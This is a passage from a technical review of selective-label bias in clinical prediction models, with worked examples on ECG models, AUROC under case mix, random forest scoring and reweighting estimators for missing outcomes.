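In the full simulation, the ECG signal takes any value from 0 to 1. Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal score for tested patients directly from the known probabilities, then used it to rank untested patients. They kept the unrecoverable share of all disease at 70% while gradually changing testing from random to the fully targeted rule above.

As testing became more targeted, the AUROC among the untested at first rose slightly, because doctors were removing unrecoverable cases from that group. It began to fall sharply about 40% of the way to fully targeted testing, dropped below 0.5 at about 60%, and ended at 0.38. A score for the visible disease alone stayed informative throughout. With fully targeted testing, the AUROC for the broad score fell below 0.5 once unrecoverable cases made up roughly 35% to 40% of all disease.

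Hidden information does not always have this effect. In the simulation by Sadhuka and colleagues, the hidden information was only random variation around the recorded risk and did not represent a separate kind of disease. Every model still ranked the censored patients better than chance.

The usual remedy for selective labels is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. If e is a patient's chance of being tested, the weight is (1 − e) / e. Schubert and colleagues compared weights that used an estimate of e from the ECG signal alone with weights that used the true e, which also depends on the alarming sign. All the models in the table predicted from the ECG signal alone. A lower Brier score is better.

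| Training label and weights | AUROC, untested | Brier score, untested |
|---|---|---|
| All disease, no weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| All disease, weights from the ECG signal | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| All disease, weights from true testing probabilities | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weighting patients based on their ECGs changed nothing. The model learns what share of patients with a given ECG are ill, and giving all of those patients the same weight leaves that share unchanged.

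The true probabilities of being tested differ between patients with the same ECG. Of the 351 tested patients with a normal ECG in the earlier table, 319 had the alarming sign. Their chance of a test was 90%, so each gets a weight of 1/9. The other 32 had a 5% chance, so each gets a weight of 19. After weighting, the 351 patients count as 649, of whom 59 have unrecoverable disease, exactly as among the real untested patients. But those 32 patients carry about 95% of the total weight, so a real study would need many tested patients to get a stable estimate. It would also need a record of everything that led doctors to order the test, and hospitals tend not to have that information.

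Training on the visible disease alone gave the same AUROC without knowledge of the testing rule, but the predicted risks were too low because they left out the unrecoverable cases. About 26% of untested patients are ill at these settings, and predicting a 26% risk for each of them would have given a Brier score of 0.19, better than 0.214. Training on the visible disease also needs labels that separate the two kinds of disease, which a doctor can often assign only after the test.

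### Heart patients with and without catheterisation

Schubert and colleagues then looked for the effect in emergency patients at an urban academic hospital, using a public data set from Nightingale Open Science. They compared 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days with 65,854 visits that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three ECG foundation models on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation, which is opening a blocked artery with a stent or bypassing it by surgery. Revascularisation followed 33% of the catheterised visits.

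Untested patients have no test result to show whether an artery was blocked, so the researchers instead used major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, a category that includes heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms and death. Such an event followed 12.7% of the untested visits.

| Model | Revascularisation, catheterised | Cardiac events, untested | Deaths, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
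| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models ranked the catheterised patients fairly well but the untested ones worse than chance. The models have different architectures, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to any one architecture.

To test the mechanism more closely, the researchers trained further models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had their arteries examined. The records distinguish several forms of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. An infarction kills heart muscle, and in an occlusion infarction an artery is completely or almost completely blocked. A STEMI is an infarction with a characteristic rise in one segment of the ECG, and an NSTEMI is one without it. In unstable angina, the blood supply falls but troponin tests show no death of heart muscle,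 and the ECG may look normal. If the mechanism is real, models trained on forms that show on the ECG should still rank untested patients well, and a model trained on unstable angina should not.

The table gives the AUROC of each model when the researchers applied it to the Nightingale patients.

| Training target in Chongqing | Revascularisation, catheterised | Cardiac events, catheterised | Cardiac events, untested |
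|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion infarction | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Acute coronary syndrome, all forms | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The last column fits the prediction. When the researchers divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by their score for occlusion infarction, the share with a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest. When they used the score for unstable angina instead, the share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. With the score for the combined diagnosis, events were common among patients with the lowest and highest scores and less common in between. These two trends largely cancel, which is why the combined model's AUROC was only 0.517.

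### Changed patients and a changed outcome

Both the outcome and the patients changed when the results fell from 0.740–0.770 to 0.381–0.478. Schubert and colleagues do not report how well the three revascularisation models predict cardiac events among the catheterised patients, so either change could explain the fall.

For the Chongqing models, the table shows the effects of changing the outcome and changing the patients separately. The combined model's AUROC drops from 0.687 to 0.573 when only the outcome changes, then to 0.517 when only the patients change. About two-thirds of the loss comes from the change of outcome. For unstable angina, the split is roughly even, and the model's AUROC for cardiac events was already 0.402, well below chance, among catheterised patients. The researchers point out that cardiac events may not mean quite the same thing in the two groups, because catheterised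 patients often receive treatment that untested patients do not.

The way the labels are defined may explain the reversal more simply. In the Chongqing training data, the counts for STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina add up exactly to the total for acute coronary syndrome, so no recording carries two of these labels. Every infarction is therefore a negative example for the unstable angina model. ECG signs of an infarction lower the model's score, even though patients with these signs are among the most likely to have a cardiac event. A model would learn to score them this way even if every patient had been catheterised.

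In the Chongqing test data, the model had an AUROC of 0.618 for unstable angina and 0.462 for the combined diagnosis. These values and the number of cases of each kind imply that a patient with an infarction scored higher than a patient without any acute coronary syndrome in at most 36% of pairs. Everyone in that comparison had undergone the definitive test. Collider bias from that selection may still have contributed, but the labels push the ranking in the same direction. Retraining the model without the infarctions would show how much of the reversal remains.

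Unstable angina also has a better short-term outlook than an infarction. In *Incidence and Outcomes of Unstable Angina*, Fadel, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 32,608 emergency patients in Detroit whose troponin was in the normal range. Of the 60 who had unstable angina, none died within 30 days, and two (3%) had an infarction. That rate is higher than among the other patients in the trial, but far lower than the 12.7% of untested Nightingale visits that were followed by a cardiac event. A model that recognised unstable angina perfectly could therefore rank patients in reverse order of their risk of cardiac events in the Nightingale data. The study also supports one premise of the mechanism, because only 17 of the 60 patients had an ECG that showed a poor blood supply.

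The NSTEMI results are harder to explain this way. An NSTEMI can also leave the ECG unremarkable, though estimates of how often vary with the definition. According to *Clinical characteristics and diagnostic challenges of non-ST-segment elevation acute coronary syndrome patients*, about 1% to 8% of patients with a confirmed NSTEMI or unstable angina have a normal first ECG. In *Impact of electrocardiographic morphology on clinical outcomes*, 204 of 362 patients treated for an NSTEMI (56%) had no significant change in the parts of the ECG that usually reveal one. In Chongqing, the NSTEMI model detected its own target much less well than the STEMI model did, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.908, yet the two did almost equally well on cardiac events among the untested. The sharp difference is between infarctions and unstable angina, as expected from the label definitions.

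The reversed rankings for death suggest another possible cause. A model that predicts revascularisation has to identify patients with an artery that a cardiologist can open. Many other patients with abnormal ECGs have heart failure, a severe infection or another dangerous illness that a stent would not help. If the model gives them low scores, those scores are correct for revascularisation but rank the patients too low for risk of death. This would be an ordinary change of target, like the one between death and intensive care, and could happen without any unrecoverable cases.

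### High-risk patients whom doctors did not test

An earlier study, *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; published in a journal in 2022), had a more encouraging result. It examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large academic hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of these tests led to treatment. The researchers built a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then applied it to patients who had no test.

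They sorted the untested patients into ten groups by predicted risk, using cut-offs that split the tested patients evenly. The highest-risk group contained 0.15% of the untested patients, and 15.6% of that group had an adverse cardiac event within 30 days. The rate was 6.8% in the next group and 1.1% among all untested patients. Common guidelines call for testing when the risk exceeds 2%. Chance differences in how often shifts tested patients also support the ranking. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die in the following year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least.

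The predicted risks were much too high. If they had been correct, 2,738 of the untested patients in the evaluation data would have tested positive, about ten times the 266 positive tests that doctors had found. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them. Doctors had evidently used the ECG and other information outside the model to avoid testing patients who were less ill than their records suggested. Without this information the model was poorly calibrated for untested patients, but it still ranked them well enough to find patients in danger.

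The inputs are one likely reason for the difference. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model used 16,405 characteristics, including age, past diagnoses, laboratory results from the previous two years and the main symptom at triage. These include information, such as chest pain, that a model with only an ECG would lack, so fewer cases are unrecoverable and the chance of a test depends less on information missing from the model. Among tested patients, the share with a positive result rose from 1% in the lowest tenth of predicted risk to 55% in the highest. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, the corresponding risk never falls below about 54%, because even tested patients with little sign of disease on the ECG had a strong hidden reason for the test.

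The model also learned from untested patients, so it is not a clean counterexample. According to the appendix of Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), it combines four smaller models, two that predicted treatment among tested patients and two that predicted adverse events among untested patients. The researchers set the four weights using 404 tested visits, and one of the adverse-event models received a negative weight, so it is unclear how much the adverse-event outcomes helped the final ranking. A version trained only on tested patients would show whether the rich inputs are enough on their own.

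The untested patients also differ. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis. When they looked for missed cases, they also left out untested patients with evidence of heart damage by the end of the visit. Schubert and colleagues excluded some patients with existing conditions, but 12.7% of their untested patients had cardiac events, compared with 1.1% in the earlier study. All their patients had an ECG, while only 27.5% of the untested patients in the earlier study did. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because even if every event there had occurred in a patient with an ECG, the rate among those patients would have been only 4%. The newer data probably contain many more people whose doctors knew they were seriously ill and had reasons not to catheterise them. A cardiac event in such a patient is weak evidence of a missed diagnosis.

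Some of the disagreement may also come from the use of different measures. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report event rates in groups of patients and say little about the order of the rest, whereas an AUROC compares every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. In the newer study, the model for the combined diagnosis also had a raised event rate among the patients it scored highest, despite an AUROC near 0.5. A hospital that contacted only those patients might have been satisfied with the model while missing patients with the lowest scores who were at equal risk.

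The earlier data allow one direct check of whether a normal ECG signals disease among tested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared ECG findings with the results of 1,261 tests, after accounting for their main model's predicted risk. The positive rate was 2.1 percentage points lower with a normal ECG (standard error 1.4), so there was no sign of the increase expected if a normal ECG signalled disease. The rate was 8.5 points lower with thickened heart muscle, which also changes the ECG. A model of revascularisation could therefore learn to give low scores to people with a strained heart, who may well be at higher risk of dying. However, most of these tests were stress tests, which doctors order on weaker suspicion than catheterisation. A normal ECG might still go with more disease among catheterised patients alone, and anyone with the Nightingale data could check this by comparing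 revascularisation rates after normal and abnormal ECGs.

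## Narrow patient groups and random forests

A model's AUROC can also fall when its target stays the same, for example if the test patients are more alike in risk than the training patients. The type of model matters too, and random forests have particular trouble with rare outcomes. Both factors could have contributed to the random forest's near-chance average AUROC in the Boston experiment.

### A correct model among similar patients

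Suppose an emergency department sees four equally large groups of patients, with risks of death of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%, and a model predicts each patient's risk exactly. The hospital admits the two riskiest groups and sends the others home.

| Patients scored | Risks of death | AUROC for death |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% | 0.80 |
| Admitted | 10%, 20% | 0.60 |
| Sent home | 0.1%, 1% | 0.71 |

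If each group has 1,000 patients, 311 die. When each patient who died is paired with each survivor, 52% of the pairs match an admitted patient who died with a survivor who was sent home. The model ranks all of these pairs correctly because the admitted patients have higher risk, but counting only admitted patients removes them. In about half of the remaining pairs, both patients have the same risk, so they tie. In another 16%, the patient who died had the lower risk, which will sometimes happen however good the model is. The AUROC is higher among patients sent home because one group there has ten times the risk of the other, compared with twice among admitted patients.

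The model is perfectly calibrated in all three rows, and no other model with the same information could rank the patients better. A model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.60 among admitted patients and still work well at the triage desk.

### Separating patient mix from a wrong model

Clinical statisticians call the range of patients in a data set its case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) compares three ways of distinguishing a change in case mix from a fault in the model. The simplest is to measure how widely the model's predictions vary in each group of patients. For a logistic regression, the measure is the standard deviation of z, the weighted sum that the model converts into a risk.

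The model-based AUROC is more informative. It is the AUROC the model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. To calculate it, researchers replace each patient's real outcome with at least 100 simulated ones. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% "dies" in about a tenth of the simulations. The gap between the AUROC in the original patients and the model-based AUROC measures the effect of case mix. Any further gap between the model-based AUROC and the observed one means the model is wrong for the new patients. In the example above, the model-based AUROC among admitted patients is 0.60, the same as the observed value, so case mix explains the whole fall from 0.80.

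Researchers can refit the model on the new patients to see how well the same features could predict outcomes with the best weights for that group.

Nieboer and colleagues tested these measures on simulated patients. When they made the new patients more alike but left the effects of the features unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.88 to 0.89. When they made the patients more varied and the effects weaker, the observed AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the model-based AUROC was 0.96. The observed AUROC can therefore stay the same even when the model has become wrong for the new patients.

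They then used one trial to build a model that takes age, movement and pupil reaction and predicts death within six months of a brain injury. They tested it on 14 other studies, three of which appear below.

| Study | Standard deviation of z | Model-based AUROC | Observed AUROC | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.80 | – | 0.71 | – |
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
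| PHARMOS | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| SAP | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Patients in SLIN were more alike than those in the original trial, and this difference in case mix accounts for most of the small fall in AUROC. In PHARMOS, case mix accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.07 fall. Refitting recovers little of the rest, so the three features evidently predicted death less well there. Patients in SAP were more varied, so the model should have done better than in the original trial. It did worse because its weights were wrong, and refitting closes the gap. A permutation test on the change in AUROC alone gave a p-value of 0.00 for all three studies, so it could not distinguish between these causes.

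Researchers interpret the gap between the observed and the model-based AUROC in different ways. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, which concerns a type of brain haemorrhage, attributes the gap to case mix. Nieboer and colleagues treat it as a measure of errors in the model.

The method also needs scores that are meant to be probabilities, and many hospital scores are not. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 overall and 0.87 among patients under 34, but 0.75 among those over 69. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of the older group reached the alert threshold, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger group. The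 AUROC may be lower for older patients because their risks of sepsis are more alike, or because the model ranks them less accurately. The model's score runs from 0 to 100 and is not a probability, so it would have to be converted into one before a model-based AUROC could be calculated. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that emergency patients vary more in their risk of sepsis than admitted patients, which would also help explain the lower AUROCs that Dutta and colleagues found after admission.

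### How a random forest scores patients

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a random forest builds and combines its trees. Each tree learns from its own random sample, which contains about 63% of the training patients. Each split uses the question about a few randomly chosen features that best separates deaths from survivals. Splitting stops when another split would leave too few patients in a group, and the final groups are called leaves.

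To score a new patient, each tree assigns the patient to a leaf. It then either votes for the more common outcome in that leaf or outputs the share of patients there who died. The forest averages the outputs of all its trees.

A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains only deaths or only survivors, and often just one patient. It therefore always predicts 0 or 1, and the forest's score is the fraction of trees that vote for death. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes an invented case in which these fractions are extremely poor probability estimates, although the forest classifies cases as accurately as any method could. A forest can classify well if its fractions fall on the correct side of one half, but a triage score must also distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

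Suppose each tree votes for death with a probability equal to the patient's true risk, independently of the other trees. The probability that none of 100 trees votes for death is then 0.99^100, or 37%, for a patient with a 1% risk, and 90% for a patient with a 0.1% risk. The table applies this calculation to the two groups that the hospital sent home in the earlier example.

| Number of trees | Patients with a score of 0 | AUROC for death |
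|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.62 |
| 500 | 31% | 0.70 |
| True risks instead of votes | 0% | 0.71 |

Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC approaches 0.5 as more pairs tie. With ten trees, the forest's AUROC is close to chance even though every vote reflects the patient's true risk.

In practice, the trees' predictions are correlated because they are trained on many of the same patients. This makes scores of 0 more common, and adding trees cannot remove them all. If nobody similar to a new patient died in the training data, even thousands of trees will all predict survival. Larger leaves help more, provided that each leaf gives the share of its patients who died. A leaf with 500 patients can give a risk of 1%, while a leaf with one patient can only give 0% or 100%. If each tree instead predicts the majority outcome in the leaf, larger leaves make the problem worse, because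 survivors outnumber deaths in almost all of them.

Trees also can't extrapolate beyond their training data. If the highest cut-off for breathing rate in a tree is 34, the tree treats rates of 35 and 60 alike. A logistic regression adds the same amount to z for every extra breath per minute, which improves its predictions if the pattern continues and otherwise causes errors.

This difference probably explains part of why the random forest did worse than the logistic regression on Sadhuka and colleagues' simulated patients. Many of the low-risk censored patients would have been near or beyond the edge of the training data, where the regression could extend the logistic pattern correctly but the forest's predictions levelled off. Deaths were too common in the simulation for a shortage of them to explain the gap.

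### Forests in clinical data

Barreñada and colleagues plotted the risks that random forests predict and found "spikes of probability" around individual training patients who had the outcome. Where many of these patients were close together, the spikes merged into a high-risk region that reflects a real pattern. A spike around a single patient is mostly noise, because the next patient with the outcome will probably be elsewhere on the plot.

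The study compared logistic regressions with random forests of 500 trees, whose leaves could be as small as two patients, on three medical data sets. Each task had more than two possible outcomes, so the study used an extension of the AUROC. In sets of patients containing one with each outcome, this measures how often a model picks out the patient who has a particular outcome. Random guessing would therefore score 1 divided by the number of outcomes.

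| Task | Chance | Forest, training patients | Forest, new patients | Regression, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Survival or cause of death after brain injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The forests performed very well on the patients they were trained on, but on new patients they outperformed the regression only for ovarian tumours. When Barreñada and colleagues used software to tune the minimum leaf size, the best values were 8 patients for ovarian tumours, 261 for brain injury and 591 for stroke. Larger leaves were therefore best for the two tasks on which the forest had performed worse than the regression.

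In the simulations, the forests' AUROC on new patients was a median of 0.025 below the best possible value, and at most 0.13 below it. In the Boston experiment, the forest's AUROC averaged about 0.12 lower than that of the logistic regression with the same target, a gap that would be near the top of this range. However, 20% of the simulated patients had the outcome, so the simulations did not cover rare outcomes.

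In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest on 9.6 million mental health visits to predict a far rarer outcome, suicide within 90 days, which followed only 24 of every 100,000 visits. Its AUROC on later visits was 0.81. They considered only minimum leaf sizes between 50,000 and 500,000 visits and chose among them by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. At the average rate, even a leaf of 50,000 visits contains about 12 that preceded a suicide, so its estimate is seldom exactly 0.

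Random forests can also perform well on selected groups of patients. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,842 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital who stayed for observation or further care. Within 72 hours, 11.6% went to intensive care, died or had another critical event. Using only triage information, a tuned random forest reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.821 for a logistic regression and 0.833 for the best model, a different kind of tree ensemble.

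Fully grown trees can also work well on the Boston data. The random forests in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues used default software settings, which grow trees fully, and had an AUROC of 0.875 for the critical outcome. Their features included age, the nurse's triage level and the patient's medical history. The critical outcome followed 6% of visits, and deaths among admitted patients are about a third as common.

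### What fits the Boston result

A narrow range of risk among the test patients could have affected only the death task, because the ICU task covered all visits. It also cannot explain why the forest did worse than the regression, because both models ranked the same patients.

The risk of death varied widely among the admitted women, even if the triage record captured little of that variation. The rates that Sadhuka and colleagues report imply that ICU admission alone would predict death among them with an AUROC of about 0.84. A narrow range of risk matters more if the forest was trained only on ICU patients, as one description of its target suggests.

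The rarity of deaths is a better explanation. Only about 2% of admitted women died, so a forest with fully grown trees would give many of these women scores at or near 0. The forest could then predict both outcomes poorly without ranking patients in reverse for either. This would also fit the remark that the forest performed well on its training target, if that remark refers to its training patients. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest had an AUROC of 0.94 on its training patients but only 0.60 when each patient was scored by trees that had not seen that patient. *Smoking Gun or Circumstantial Evidence* reports a fall from 0.998 to 0.687 for a forest that looked for disease-related gene variants. Setting the minimum leaf size to 10% of the sample eliminated the overfitting.

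The forest's expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to reconcile with scores near 0. ECE cannot exceed the average score plus the outcome rate. For women, the outcome rates average about 0.04 over the two tasks and the reported ECE is 0.285, so the forest's scores must have averaged at least about 0.25.

Rebalancing the training data, for example by discarding most survivors, could produce such high scores. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, found that these corrections make predicted risks too high and that recalibration cannot always fix the problem. According to *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), the size of the error in forests trained on rebalanced data can depend on how many features the trees consider at each split. With more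 features to choose from, the trees become more alike and their average prediction moves closer to 0 or 1.

The ECE could also be large because of how it was calculated. Some researchers average the gaps across groups of scores without giving larger groups more weight. A few patients with high scores could then produce a large ECE even if nearly everyone else scored 0. The same method could have inflated the errors of the logistic regressions. Sadhuka and colleagues do not give their formula, so the ECE is not decisive evidence against ties.

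To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could train one forest to predict death and another to predict ICU admission, using the same admitted patients, and repeat this with minimum leaf sizes from one patient to several thousand. The researcher would then use each forest to rank new admitted patients and calculate separate AUROCs for death and ICU admission. The researcher could also train a forest on ICU patients alone and calculate the model-based AUROC of a well-calibrated model.

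| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Each forest is good on its own target and poor on the other at every leaf size | Change of target |
| Both forests are poor on their own targets with tiny leaves and improve with larger ones | Ties and noise from fully grown trees |
| A forest trained on all admitted patients predicts death well, but one trained on ICU patients does not | Narrow training group |
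| All models have a low AUROC for death, close to the model-based value | Admitted patients too similar in predicted risk |

More than one of these results could occur together. The researcher should tune the leaf size before looking at the other outcome, because a forest that was trained on deaths but cannot rank patients by their risk of death provides little evidence about the effect of changing the outcome.

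## Measuring performance where outcomes are missing

A triage model scores every patient who arrives, but a hospital learns how a stay ended only for the patients its doctors admit. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. Researchers can reweight the outcomes they have, compare doctors who make different decisions about similar patients, calculate the range of results the data allow, or look for the missing outcomes in another source.

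### Reweighting the recorded outcomes

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a model will work on its patients before adopting it. It has the patients' features but not their outcomes. The developers have outcomes from another hospital, but only for patients whom doctors there chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows that these records are enough to estimate the model's average loss at the new hospital if four assumptions hold. The loss can be any measure of error for a single patient, such as the squared difference between score and outcome.

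| Assumption | How it could fail in an emergency department |
|---|---|
| Patients with the same features have the same risk whether or not their outcome is on record | Doctors test the patients who look grey and sweaty |
| A patient with given features has the same risk at both hospitals | One hospital treats infections faster |
| Every kind of patient has some chance of a recorded outcome | Nobody admits a patient with a sprained wrist |
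| No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital | The first hospital sees hardly anyone over 90 |

The data cannot confirm the first two assumptions, because checking them would require the missing outcomes. If all four hold, then

average loss at new hospital = average over first hospital of [p_new(x) / p_first(x)] × [D / π(x)] × loss

p_new(x) and p_first(x) are the shares of patients with features x at the new hospital and the first hospital. D is 1 if a patient's outcome is on record and 0 if not, and π(x) is the chance that the outcome of a patient with features x is on record. The first ratio corrects for the difference in patient mix between the hospitals, and the second corrects for which outcomes are recorded. The following invented example has 1,000 patients at the first hospital.

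| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at first hospital | 800 | 200 |
| Outcomes on record | 400 | 40 |
| Average loss | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients at new hospital | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each recorded outcome | (0.5 / 0.8) × 2 = 1.25 | (0.5 / 0.2) × 5 = 12.5 |

The average loss over the 440 recorded outcomes is 0.064. Correcting only for selection gives 0.080, and correcting only for patient mix gives 0.093. With both corrections, the estimate is (400 × 1.25 × 0.05 + 40 × 12.5 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.125, which is the correct average loss for the new hospital. The 40 older patients account for half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few patients.

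AUROC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging individual losses. The same weights still work if each pair is weighted by the product of its two patients' weights.

In practice, researchers must estimate the weights, and errors in them carry over to the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore add a second model, which predicts the loss from a patient's features:

estimate = average predicted loss at new hospital + weighted average of (actual loss − predicted loss) at first hospital

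Suppose the second model predicts a loss of 0.16 for older patients instead of 0.20. The first term is then 0.105. The recorded losses of the 40 older patients average 0.04 higher than predicted, so the correction adds 40 × 12.5 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.020 and the estimate is again 0.125. If the second model is right, the differences average zero and wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors. For example, if the weight were also wrong, at 10 instead of 12.5, the estimate would be 0.121. The researchers fit the weights and the second model on one set of patients and compute the estimate on another, so that overfitting does not distort it.

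The third assumption is the least likely to hold in triage. If all doctors send a certain kind of patient home, there are no hospital outcomes to reweight for those patients. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail with selective labels even when decision-makers use only recorded information. The meaning of the estimate also depends on the outcome. A patient has a troponin level whether or not a doctor orders the test, but a patient at home cannot die in hospital. For in-hospital death, the formula estimates how well the model would predict deaths if the hospital admitted everyone.

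### Tests on intensive care records

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on eICU, a public database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from one large hospital and kept 730 others for evaluation. Three hospitals, each with 1,049 to 2,120 patients and a different mix of ages or ethnic groups, served as the new hospital.

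In the first test, the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true loss. Older patients had higher risks, and about 30% of outcomes were recorded. The bias-corrected estimator had the smallest average error at all three hospitals. Correcting only for patient mix overestimated the loss, and the error grew as recording depended more on age. When the researchers also counted random variation, correcting only for patient mix did about as well as the bias-corrected estimator at one hospital, correcting only for selection did about as well at another, and no method was clearly best at the third.

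The simulated selection was also mild. The published settings imply that, even at the strongest level, patients in their eighties had about a 25% chance of a recorded outcome, compared with 31% for patients under 80. About half of the patients under 60 had the outcome, as did more than 90% of the older ones, so the test provides little evidence about rare outcomes such as death after discharge. Another weakness is the loss, the absolute difference between score and outcome, which favours overconfident models. For a patient with a 10% risk, a correct score of 0.10 has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while a score of 0 has an expected error of 0.10. The estimator would work equally well with the squared difference, which does not have this fault.

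The second test used real laboratory results, including troponin and blood oxygen, which were recorded only if a doctor had ordered them in the first 12 or 24 hours. The true loss is unknown, so the test can show only how much the estimated loss depends on the method. For a marker of heart strain at two hospitals and for low blood oxygen at one, the uncorrected loss was significantly lower than the bias-corrected estimate. In several other cases, the methods roughly agreed.

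Finally, the researchers violated one assumption at a time in simulated data. The bias-corrected estimator worked well when some kinds of patients had no recorded outcomes, or when the new hospital had many patients of a kind that was rare at the first. But every method became more biased when a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance that it was recorded. This happens when clinicians act on signs that nobody writes down, and reweighting by the recorded features cannot fix it, as in Schubert and colleagues' ECG simulation.

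### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which allows for information that decision-makers used but the data don't record. It relies on some decision-makers selecting a larger share of people than others do.

Suppose a rota assigns patients with chest pain to two doctors, so that each sees 1,000 similar patients. Doctor A tests 100 patients and finds 20 blocked arteries. Doctor B tests 60 and finds 14. To compare a model with Doctor B, we can rank A's 100 tested patients by the model's score and keep the top 60. If these include 18 of the 20 blockages, the model finds four more than B with the same number of tests. The comparison uses only real test results, so we don't have to guess what untested patients had.

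The method works only when patients are assigned to doctors effectively at random and at least one doctor tests many of them. It also can't count blockages that the model would have found among the 900 patients whom A did not test. Part of the model's success may be due to A's judgment, since A chose the 100 patients using signs that are not in the model's data. And the result applies to one rate of testing, whereas an AUROC covers the whole ranking.

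*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied the same logic to 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only those at home can fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to appear. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

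Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had started with the people the model scored highest, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3%, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing as many people as they did. These estimates involve jailing only people whom lenient judges released, so those people's behaviour is on record.

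Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy that would release some people whom judges had jailed. They filled in the missing outcomes for these people using similar people who went free, again assuming that judges use no hidden information. The policy would reduce failures to appear by about 25% at the same jailing rate. The researchers report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might know.

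The Boston data are poorly suited to this approach. The emergency tables that Johnson and colleagues describe do not identify the doctor, and the wider database identifies the admitting provider only for patients who were admitted. A researcher therefore can't calculate each doctor's admission rate, although codes for who ordered laboratory tests might help identify the doctor for some patients. Comparing shifts would not work either, because the curators moved each patient's dates by a different amount.

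### Bounds on performance

Researchers who doubt the assumptions can report a range instead of a single estimate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision-maker has information that is not in the record. It gives single estimates only under assumptions like those of Ulichney and Coston.

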